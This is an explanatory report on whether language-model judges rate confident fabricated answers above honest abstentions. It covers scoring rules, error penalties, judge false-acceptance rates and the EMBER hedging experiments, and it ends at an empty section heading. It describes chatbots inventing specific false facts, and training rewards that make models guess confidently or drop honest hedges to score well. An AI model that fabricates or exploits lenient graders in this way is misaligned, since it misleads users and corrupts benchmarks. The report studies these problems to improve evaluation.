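# Do LLM judges prefer fabricated answers to honest abstentions? Evidence and consequences for benchmarks and training

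## Grading by language models, and what counts as an honest abstention

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers and companies now often assess a model's answers by having another language model, called a judge, grade or rank them. Judges supply scores for benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. They also supply the reward in training, the signal that makes some answers more likely and others less. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe judges as what people turn to when no answer key exists. Some training runs instead use a reward model, which has learned from preference data (records of which of two answers a rater liked better) to give any answer a numerical score.

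A judge may mistakenly score a fabricated answer above an honest abstention. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. It fabricates when it lacks the answer but gives a specific, plausible and false one with no sign of doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports a typical case of fabrication. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and it produced three different titles, all wrong. If a judge gives any of those titles more credit than "I don't know", a benchmark or training run that relies on the judge will reward fabrication over abstention.

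### How a judge works

Code can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing each answer with the key. Free text is harder to grade, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Many of their questions ask for something like a travel blog post about Hawaii, which has no single right answer, so counting the words it shares with a sample answer works poorly. Human graders can handle such questions but are slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tried GPT-4 instead. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The study mainly measured helpfulness and left honesty to later work.

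Short factual answers also need a grader that can interpret them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. Even with such questions, a model may give the names of Barack Obama's daughters as "sasha and malia obama" or in a paragraph with their birth dates, and a program that compares strings of characters would reject both.

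A judge prompt is a template with slots for the question and the material to grade. In pointwise judging, the judge receives one answer and returns a score or a label. In pairwise judging, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The default prompts of Zheng and colleagues list the same six criteria for both formats: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The pointwise prompt also requires a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. Accuracy is only one of the six criteria, and an abstention has little depth and almost no detail. Neither prompt includes instructions for grading an admission of ignorance.

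Either form can include the correct answer in the prompt (reference-guided judging) or leave it out (reference-free judging). Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, and the answer it is grading can mislead it even when that knowledge is sufficient. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly calculated a total of $280 for some books when it solved the problem on its own. When it judged a wrong answer of $295, it worked through the same sum, arrived at $295 and declared that answer correct. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, a false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers a judge marks as correct) of 70%. Adding a reference to the prompt reduced the rate to 15%. The sample is tiny, and the reference was GPT-4's own earlier solution. A judge can produce its own reference for sums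 it can do, but for an obscure fact it does not know, that reference might itself be a fabrication.

Other weaknesses of judges have been known since the same period. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, Claude-v1 in 24%. Padding an answer with a rephrased copy of its own list fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91% of 23 trials and GPT-4 in 9%. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also gave their own answers higher win rates than humans did, by 10% and 25%, but Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a self-preference bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues twelve biases. One of them, authority bias, is close to the present subject because it is tested by adding an invented book citation to the worse of two answers, but none of the twelve tests compares an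 abstention with a false answer.

### Calibration, and what humility asks

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, which is that a well-calibrated model that reports 70% confidence on a set of questions gets about 70% of them right. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

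Calibration is different from accuracy, and a model that gets most questions wrong can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives a confidence for each. It reports 75% on 40 of them and gets 30 right, and it reports 20% on the other 60 and gets 12 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, although only 42 of its answers are right. If only 20 of the first 40 had been right, it would have been overconfident on those by 25 points. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

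"Calibrated humility" turns this into a rule: a model should answer when it is probably right, state any doubt, and abstain when it lacks the knowledge. In the example, the model would give mildly qualified answers to the 40 questions and decline the other 60. Guessing on those 60 would add 12 right answers and 48 wrong ones. The rule doesn't set how sure a model must be before it answers, because that depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

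Developers profess much the same ideal. OpenAI counts abstaining as part of humility, one of its core values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models, includes among the components of honesty that Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" (quoted in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*). However, Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested in 2024 consistently overstated their confidence, although they were right more often when their stated confidence was higher.

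### One question, four responses

One of the sample questions in SimpleQA asks for the day, month and year on which the RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* as Gold. The answer is October 23, 2018. Few people know this, and a model may well not. Here are four responses, made up for illustration:

- Plain and correct: "The RIAA certified it Gold on October 23, 2018."
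- Hedged and correct: "I think it was October 23, 2018, but I'm not certain."
- Fabricated: "The RIAA certified it Gold on November 14, 2018."
- Abstaining: "I don't know when it was certified Gold."

A hedged answer gives an answer but marks it as uncertain. The table shows how each protocol treats the four kinds of response. The reference-free rows show what the protocol permits, not measured results.

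| Protocol | Plain, correct | Hedged, correct | Fabricated | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, with reference, three grades | correct | correct | incorrect | not attempted |
| Pointwise, with reference, right or wrong only | right | right | wrong | no credit, same as wrong |
| Pointwise, no reference, 1 to 10 | high | high, unless the hedge costs points | as high as the plain answer, if the judge does not know the date | open; little detail to reward |
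| Pairwise, with reference | beats the fabrication and the abstention | beats the fabrication and the abstention | loses to both correct answers; open against the abstention | loses to both correct answers; open against the fabrication |
| Pairwise, no reference | looks no better than the fabrication, if the judge does not know the date | may lose to the fabrication | may beat everything except the plain answer | open against all three |

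The top row follows the SimpleQA grader, which sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted before scoring. Its prompt allows hedging as long as the response contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is heavily hedged. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a similar prompt with an explicit instruction to ignore linguistic cues. This approach seems to work when answers are short and the grader has a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

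In the pairwise row with a reference, the reference shows that November 14 is false, but the judge must still decide whether a false date is worse than no date. The reference-guided prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists correctness and helpfulness as the criteria and doesn't settle that question.

A grader should rank the two correct answers first, the abstention below them and the fabrication last. OpenAI likewise says that "errors are worse than abstentions". Someone who reads the abstention knows to look the date up, whereas someone who reads the fabrication has a wrong date and no reason to check it. The difference hardly matters for a date on a record label's press release. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) gives a medical example where it matters more, in which one model admits that it has no reliable information about a drug interaction and another invents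 a dose and claims 80% confidence.

It is less obvious how to rank the hedged correct answer against the plain one. The hedge is too cautious if the model gets nine in ten such questions right, and the plain answer is too confident if it gets only six in ten right. A single response isn't enough to tell which is the case, so a grader of factual correctness should call it a tie. A hedged wrong answer ("I think it was November 14") arguably belongs between the abstention and the fabrication because it warns the reader that it may be wrong, though SimpleQA does not make this distinction.

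All this assumes that the model really does not know the date when it abstains. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ranks abstentions and answers according to the context the model receives. One of its questions is whether a trial judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. When the model receives a passage containing the relevant rule, a grounded answer ranks above "the provided context is insufficient". When the researchers remove the passage, the abstention ranks above a substantive answer, however fluent. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that merely adding an "Unknown" option to certain questions makes models abstain on a large scale, including on questions they can answer correctly.

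### Refusals and vague answers

Some papers define abstention more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, whether because the query is unanswerable, the model lacks confidence, or an answer would conflict with human values. Under that definition, a model that declines to explain how to build a weapon abstains. But the model may know the answer, so its refusal is not evidence of whether it is honest about the limits of its knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. It tests models on questions that nobody could answer definitively as posed, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing.

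AbstentionBench's definition is generous in another way, because it treats communicating "uncertainty or caveats" as one way of not answering directly. The hedged October date might therefore count as an abstention on AbstentionBench, while SimpleQA would call it correct. Wen and colleagues have a middle category, partial abstention, for responses such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Models also make mistakes when identifying abstentions. The small model that does this for AbstentionBench agreed with human annotation 88% of the time.

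A different problem is that vague answers are counted together with honest abstentions. A fifth response to the album question could be "It went Gold after strong early sales", which contradicts nothing, admits nothing and doesn't answer the question. Under the SimpleQA definitions it counts as not attempted, just as "I don't know" does. Under the grader's prompt, so does "around 100k" when the correct figure is 120k. *Cortex* (2026) explicitly uses one label for responses that admit ignorance, refuse to answer or are too vague to make a factual claim. The label can even include failures of the grader, since *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts any question as not attempted if GPT-5-mini, the judge, does not return a usable grade.

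So "not attempted" includes evasive answers as well as honest abstentions, and a benchmark that rewards the whole category rewards evasion too. OpenAI (2025) discourages evasion in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It rejects "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where a clear answer exists, and gives the example of a model that treats whether tall people should be allowed to play sports as a complex question.

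### Three claims that need separate evidence

Judges might mark down hedged but correct answers, they might rank fabrications above abstentions, and scoring rules might give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the others are false.

Researchers test whether judges penalise hedging by adding "I think" or "I'm not certain" to a correct answer, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the grades. These experiments find a penalty. But both versions of the answer are correct, so the experiments don't show how the judge would grade a false one. A judge could take a point off the hedged but correct October date and still give the false November date no points.

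Testing whether judges prefer fabrications to abstentions requires giving the same judge a false answer and an abstention, with no correct answer to choose instead. The test also needs to control for length and position, because known biases involving either could produce the result by themselves. A judge without a reference answer may prefer the November date because it lacks the knowledge to mark it wrong, which is a false acceptance. Or it may rate the date as wrong or doubtful and still prefer an attempt to an abstention. Putting the correct date in the prompt largely removes the first cause, so if the preference remains, the problem is the judge's grading standard.

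Reading a scoring rule is enough to tell whether it rewards guessing, without an experiment on judges. The abstention credit is the score that a grading scheme gives to "I don't know". If only correct answers earn points, this credit is zero, the same as for an error, so guessing improves a model's expected score even under a flawless judge. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and left 1.0% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, and left 35.0% unattempted. Counting only correct answers puts GPT-4o well ahead and ignores its higher error rate. Some tests use an open rubric, in which the question states how correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk.

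A better scoring rule still depends on the judge applying it correctly. Under a rubric that gives one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and minus one for an error, the model should lose a point for the November date. If the judge accepts that date as correct, the model gains a point instead.

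## How scoring rules and judge errors make guessing pay

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of why language models guess when they could abstain. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a September 2025 preprint from OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked. According to the theory, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast body of text, leaves the model with plausible errors about facts that the text rarely states. Later stages could remove these errors, but developers compare models by accuracy, and under that measure a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

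The theory assumes that graders can tell right answers from wrong ones, but judges often can't. Their mistakes can cancel a penalty for guessing or make it far too harsh.

### Why pretraining leaves errors on rarely stated facts

Models repeat some errors from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if the text had none. They compare writing correct statements with the seemingly easier task of telling correct statements from wrong ones. In a test of the second task, half the statements come from the error-free training text and half are wrong statements drawn at random. Any language model can be scored on this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible wrong statements, a probability above 1/E counts as classifying the statement as valid.

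Each wrong statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. The model wrongly calls a statement valid only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/E, twice that share. The model's error rate when writing is therefore at least about twice its error rate on the test, so a model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also write wrong birthdays.

The exact theorem subtracts two terms from this bound. The first is the ratio of valid to wrong statements, which is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures a weak form of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's own output above the 1/E line and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining tends to make this difference small, but a model for which it is large can avoid errors. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions and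 replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. OpenAI uses this example to argue that fabrication is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining.

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory predicts that the rate of fabrication after pretraining is at least roughly the share of singletons, which are facts stated in exactly one training example. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Kalai and Vempala proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer theorem also covers prompts, and it holds even when the training text contains honest abstentions, so adding more "I don't know" to the text would not solve the problem.

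The 20% figure applies to very large samples, because the theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For dates, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million, before subtracting any miscalibration.

Rarity does not explain every error. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, as the theory predicts, because the training text mentions them often. But titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, since authors publicise their work, and models still often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The date on which *Cry Pretty* went Gold is presumably mentioned rarely, like a birthday in an obituary.

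### Why accuracy favours a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a model with a 2% chance of guessing the album date scores 0.02 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because some answer always has a chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

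Two newer OpenAI models repeat the pattern of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, so o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. Better models and web search will raise accuracy, but some questions have no findable answer, and the scoring rule still favours guessing on those.

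### A penalty sets the confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence above which the evaluator wants an answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

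At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, but the *Nature* version does not contain this error.) If a model is 80% sure of the album date, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and makes the score plain accuracy, while setting t to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points per error.

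An evaluator can get the same behaviour by giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, in which a threshold of 0.85 means that a correct answer earns 0.15, an error loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general formula, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1970. The threshold equals the score for an abstention minus the score for an error, divided by the score for a correct answer minus the score for an error. Any two rules with the same threshold rank models in the same order, so the threshold is the only number an evaluator has to choose when designing such a rule.

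That number depends on how much harm an error does, and evaluators will disagree about it. Making up what an acronym stands for is less harmful than making up the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold openly in the rubric, so that it is known even if it is somewhat arbitrary. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT set a precedent by deducting marks for wrong answers and telling candidates so in advance.

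The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Ravikumar rescored eight models' 2024 SimpleQA results. GPT-4o is second of the eight on accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it falls to sixth, at −22.6 points per 100 questions, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions and scored −14.5. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, the two models that abstained most, take the top two places. A program that always abstains would score 0 and beat all eight models at both penalties. Even with a penalty of 1, a model must be right on more than half of the questions it attempts to score above 0, and none of the eight was right on more than 47%.

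*TIAR* (2026) criticises the rule that awards +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering earns more than abstaining on average only if the chance of being correct is above 0.5, and the paper objects that this threshold is the same however hard the questions are. It proposes an abstention reward that varies with the model's success on each question: 1 if all its sampled attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. However, answering and abstaining still earn the same on average when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold remains at 0.5. The change does make the rewards more extreme, which may help training. The original criticism is also mistaken, because a fixed threshold expresses how bad an error is and doesn't imply that all questions are equally hard.

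### What one threshold leaves out

A different objection, from Burns (2025) in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, is that a threshold accounts for how much a model believes its best answer but ignores how the rest of its belief is spread. The table shows two models on a multiple-choice question to which Burns adds an "I don't know" option. The correct answer is C.

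| | A | B | C | D | I don't know | Burns's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | +0.12 |

Both models pick C, so they score the same on accuracy and under a rule that penalises errors. But Model 1 assigns most of its remaining probability to wrong answers, while Model 2 assigns most of it to not knowing. Burns argues that Model 1 is more dangerous to rely on.

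The Distributional Correctness Score is meant to tell them apart. It takes the probability of the correct answer, subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers, and multiplies the result by one minus the probability of "I don't know". Model 1 scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. The score runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to +1 for complete confidence in the right one, and a full abstention scores 0.

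Evaluators can also weight wrong answers more heavily. A weight of 3 moves the threshold for guessing to 0.75, just as a penalty of 3 does in the rule of Kalai and colleagues. (Burns's printed definition does not allow wrong answers to weigh more than right ones, which must be an oversight, since the paper itself recommends the weight of 3.)

Burns applied the score to six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge where it answered 67.8% of questions correctly. The largest model has about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

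The score works better as a diagnostic than as an incentive. Burns acknowledges that it is not a proper scoring rule (one under which a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true beliefs). Suppose a model's best answer is right with probability p, and the model assigns a total probability x to answers and the rest to "I don't know". With equal weights, it does best to put all of x on its best answer, which gives an expected score of (2p − 1)x². This is greatest at x = 1 if p is above 0.5, and at x = 0 if p is below. A model that maximised the score would therefore answer with total confidence or abstain completely, rather than spread its probability carefully as Model 2 does. A penalty of 1 rewards the same policy.

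Calculating the score also requires a probability for every possible answer. These are available in multiple-choice tests, but a judge grading free text has only the response.

### Adding an imperfect judge

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes language-model judges that give credit to wrong solutions and rule-based checkers that reject right ones, for instance because they require an exact match. Kalai and colleagues mention that judges sometimes pass long wrong answers, even in mathematics, but their formula omits this error. The derivation below, which is original to this report, includes it.

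Suppose a judge accepts right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f, the false-acceptance rate. An accepted answer earns 1 point and a rejected one earns −λ. An abstention, which the judge always recognises, earns a. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the judge accepts it with probability

A = ps + (1−p)f = f + p(s−f).

The expected score for answering is A − λ(1−A). This is greater than a when A is greater than τ, where

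τ = (a+λ)/(1+λ).

With a perfect judge A equals p, so τ is the threshold that the designer of the rule intended. With an imperfect judge that still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, answering pays when

p > (τ−f)/(s−f).

The table gives the resulting thresholds for an abstention credit of 0.

| Judge | s | f | Penalty 1 (τ = 0.50) | Penalty 3 (τ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (τ = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
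| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Very lenient | 1 | 0.5 | 0 (always answer) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.82 | never answer | never answer |

With a penalty of 1 and a perfect judge, a model that is 40% sure of the album date has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points for answering, so it should abstain. The lenient judge accepts its answer 58% of the time, which raises the expected score to 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. Once f reaches 0.5, with s above it, the penalty no longer discourages guessing, because any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected score.

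The effect can set in suddenly. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model had a 20% chance of being right on 60 of them. At f = 0.3 the threshold is 0.29, so the model should still decline all 60. At f = 0.4 the threshold drops to 0.17, and the model gains by guessing on all 60, although 48 of those guesses will be wrong.

A strict judge has the opposite effect. An answer with a 75% chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 points from a perfect judge. The strict judge in the table accepts such an answer only 46% of the time, so answering loses an average of 0.075 points. The model would therefore score better by abstaining, even though its answer is probably correct.

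A higher penalty makes the rule more robust to lenient judges but more fragile with strict ones. With a penalty of 3, the very lenient judge produces a threshold of 0.50, the same as a perfect judge with a penalty of 1. But if s is no higher than τ, answering can never score better on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 9, if a judge wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, even a model that is certain of its answer can at best match the score for abstaining.

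An evaluator who knew s and f could adjust the penalty to correct for them. With the lenient judge, raising it from 1 to about 1.86 would restore a threshold of 0.50. But f probably varies between questions. A judge without a reference answer probably accepts more false answers about obscure facts, where a model most needs to abstain. A penalty based on the average f would be too small for those questions.

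False acceptances do more harm when a model can abstain than they do in ordinary training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) analyses a common training method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. If the judge accepts wrong answers at rate f and right answers at a higher rate s, every answer has an expected reward of at least f. Subtracting the average removes this shared amount and leaves a training signal scaled by s − f, which is weaker than with a perfect judge but still favours right answers. When the group includes "I don't know", f no longer cancels out, because it raises the expected reward for guessing but not for abstaining.

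The formula also covers a judge that identifies a fabrication and still scores it above an abstention. In that case a is lower than −λ and τ is negative, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining at any level of confidence, even if f is zero.

### What the theory assumes and cannot show

All these thresholds mark when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, but a model does not necessarily follow them. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), following them requires that abstention be an available reply, that the model have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and that it apply the threshold to that probability.

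Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions that stated the threshold. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04.

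Larger models respond more to the threshold. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested with open rubrics mostly abstained more as it rose, yet all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A model that followed the rule and knew its own chances could not average less than zero, since it could always abstain and score zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of being right. If a model believes it is 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

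Moon's result counts less against the theory than it seems to, because a scoring rule can shape a model that doesn't understand it. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, and developers keep the versions that score well. Yue and Vance trained models with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", which also gives τ = 0.5. As the formula predicts, models trained with a lenient judge answered everything, while those trained with strict judges refused questions they could answer.

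Such a derivation cannot give the size of f for real judges, and the few figures available so far differ widely. In the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 70% of wrong answers when it had no reference answer, and at that rate a penalty of 1 would not deter any guessing. With a reference it accepted 15%, which would put the threshold at 0.41 if it also accepted every right answer. The SimpleQA grader disagreed with human readers on only two of 300 responses, so its errors would hardly move the threshold.

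The theory also covers only three kinds of response: correct, incorrect and "I don't know". OpenAI concedes that this is a "false trichotomy", because errors differ in seriousness and doubt comes in degrees. The formula can account for a hedged answer only through the rates at which a judge accepts it. If a judge accepts right answers less often when they are hedged, and wrong ones no more often, a model scores higher by leaving the hedge out, however low its confidence.

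## Experiments on hedged answers

To find out whether judges penalise hedging, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in the words that express confidence. If a judge accepts fewer of the hedged versions over many pairs, the hedging is the likely cause.

A full test adds hedges to wrong answers as well as right ones. A judge that treats a hedge as a sign of error will reject more of both. In a study that looked only at wrong answers, hedges would therefore appear to make the judge more accurate.

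### EMBER

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, ran what they believe was the first study of how phrases of certainty and doubt affect LLM judges. Their benchmark, EMBER, first appeared in a 2024 preprint. They took the 20 phrases of certainty and 20 of doubt that earlier research found language models used most often, and sampled them by frequency. GPT-4o then worked one phrase into each answer without changing its content. The researchers checked the results and edited a few by hand.

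One part of EMBER tests pointwise judging with a reference answer. It uses 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, to questions from two general-knowledge datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. People had marked each answer as right or wrong. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and one answer to grade, and replies only "Yes" or "No". Lee and colleagues tested five judges widely used in 2024, from the small open model Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

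Hedging affected Llama-3-8B the most. On GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, it accepted 91.4% of the correct answers when they were plain and 53.6% when they were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, 84.9% compared with 46.2% when they were plain. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted over both question sets.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
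|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

(Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favours answers with such phrases. However, their main results for this judge appear to have the right and wrong answers swapped. Their separate results for the two question sets, which agree with the row above, show a small penalty like the others.)

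All five judges accepted hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. Hedging did not make Llama-3-8B much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the gap between its acceptance rates for the two shrank only from 42 to 35 points. Readers are better off with a wrong answer that carries a warning than with a plain one, but the judges accepted the plain one more often.

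These rates would reward a model for leaving out hedges. If an answer has an even chance of being right, a judge with GPT-4o's average rates would accept the plain version about 55% of the time and the hedged version about 43%. If an accepted answer earns a point and a rejected one loses a point, the plain version gains 0.11 points on average and the hedged version loses 0.15. Abstaining scores zero, so a model would do better to guess confidently than to abstain, and worst if it added an honest hedge to the same guess.

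Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust. The two Llama models fit this conclusion, since the larger one lost only 3 points when right answers were hedged and the smaller one lost 47. But GPT-4o lost 19 points, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5. The size of the penalty also depends on which system wrote the answers. When New Bing's right answers were hedged, GPT-4o lost less than 7 points.

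Adding a phrase of certainty, such as "I am confident that", also lowered judges' acceptance of GPT-4's right answers, from 95.0% to 90.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 92.7% to 91.2% for GPT-4o. Most judges preferred plain answers, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones.

### EMBER's pairwise test

In the other part of EMBER, judges choose between two outputs. This part has 823 instructions, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds, each with one correct and one incorrect output. The judge gets no reference and may not declare a tie. Lee and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct output.

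| Judge | Both plain | Right plain, wrong hedged | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 90.3% |

Every judge became less accurate when the correct output was hedged and more accurate when the incorrect output was hedged. In the first case, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell slightly below chance. GPT-4o was among the most robust judges in this experiment, although it was vulnerable when grading factual answers one at a time. For all five judges, a plain wrong output lowered accuracy more than an emphatic one.

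A judge without a reference answer has some reason to treat a hedge as evidence of error, since hedged answers would be wrong more often if models hedged only when unsure. EMBER adds hedges whether or not the answer is right, so hedges in this test don't indicate whether the answer is wrong. In practice, though, a judge that marks down hedges would penalise well-calibrated models for being open about their doubts.

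Lee and colleagues also tested whether people react in the same way. They gave 100 of the factual answers to nine people, with three grading the plain versions, three the emphatic ones and three the hedged ones. Accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% for the hedged ones. The sample is small, and the graders checked answers against a reference, so the result applies to people who are checking facts. It does not show what people or reward models prefer when they have no reference to settle the matter.

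The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's outputs, its win rate fell to 22.8%. This is a worst case, because a well-calibrated model would not hedge every answer.

Two changes to the prompt had mixed effects on how Llama-3-70B judged hedged answers. Asking it to reason before choosing between two outputs cut the penalty for hedging in the correct one from 16.5 to 7.7 points, but raised the penalty for hedging in GPT-4's correct factual answers from 3.0 to 13.6 points. Warning it that hedging phrases may be deceptive slightly reduced the penalty in pairwise comparisons, but the penalty on factual answers was still 4.3 points. Lee and colleagues say both changes improve robustness, but their figures support this only for pairwise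 comparisons.

### PolyJudge-Uncertain

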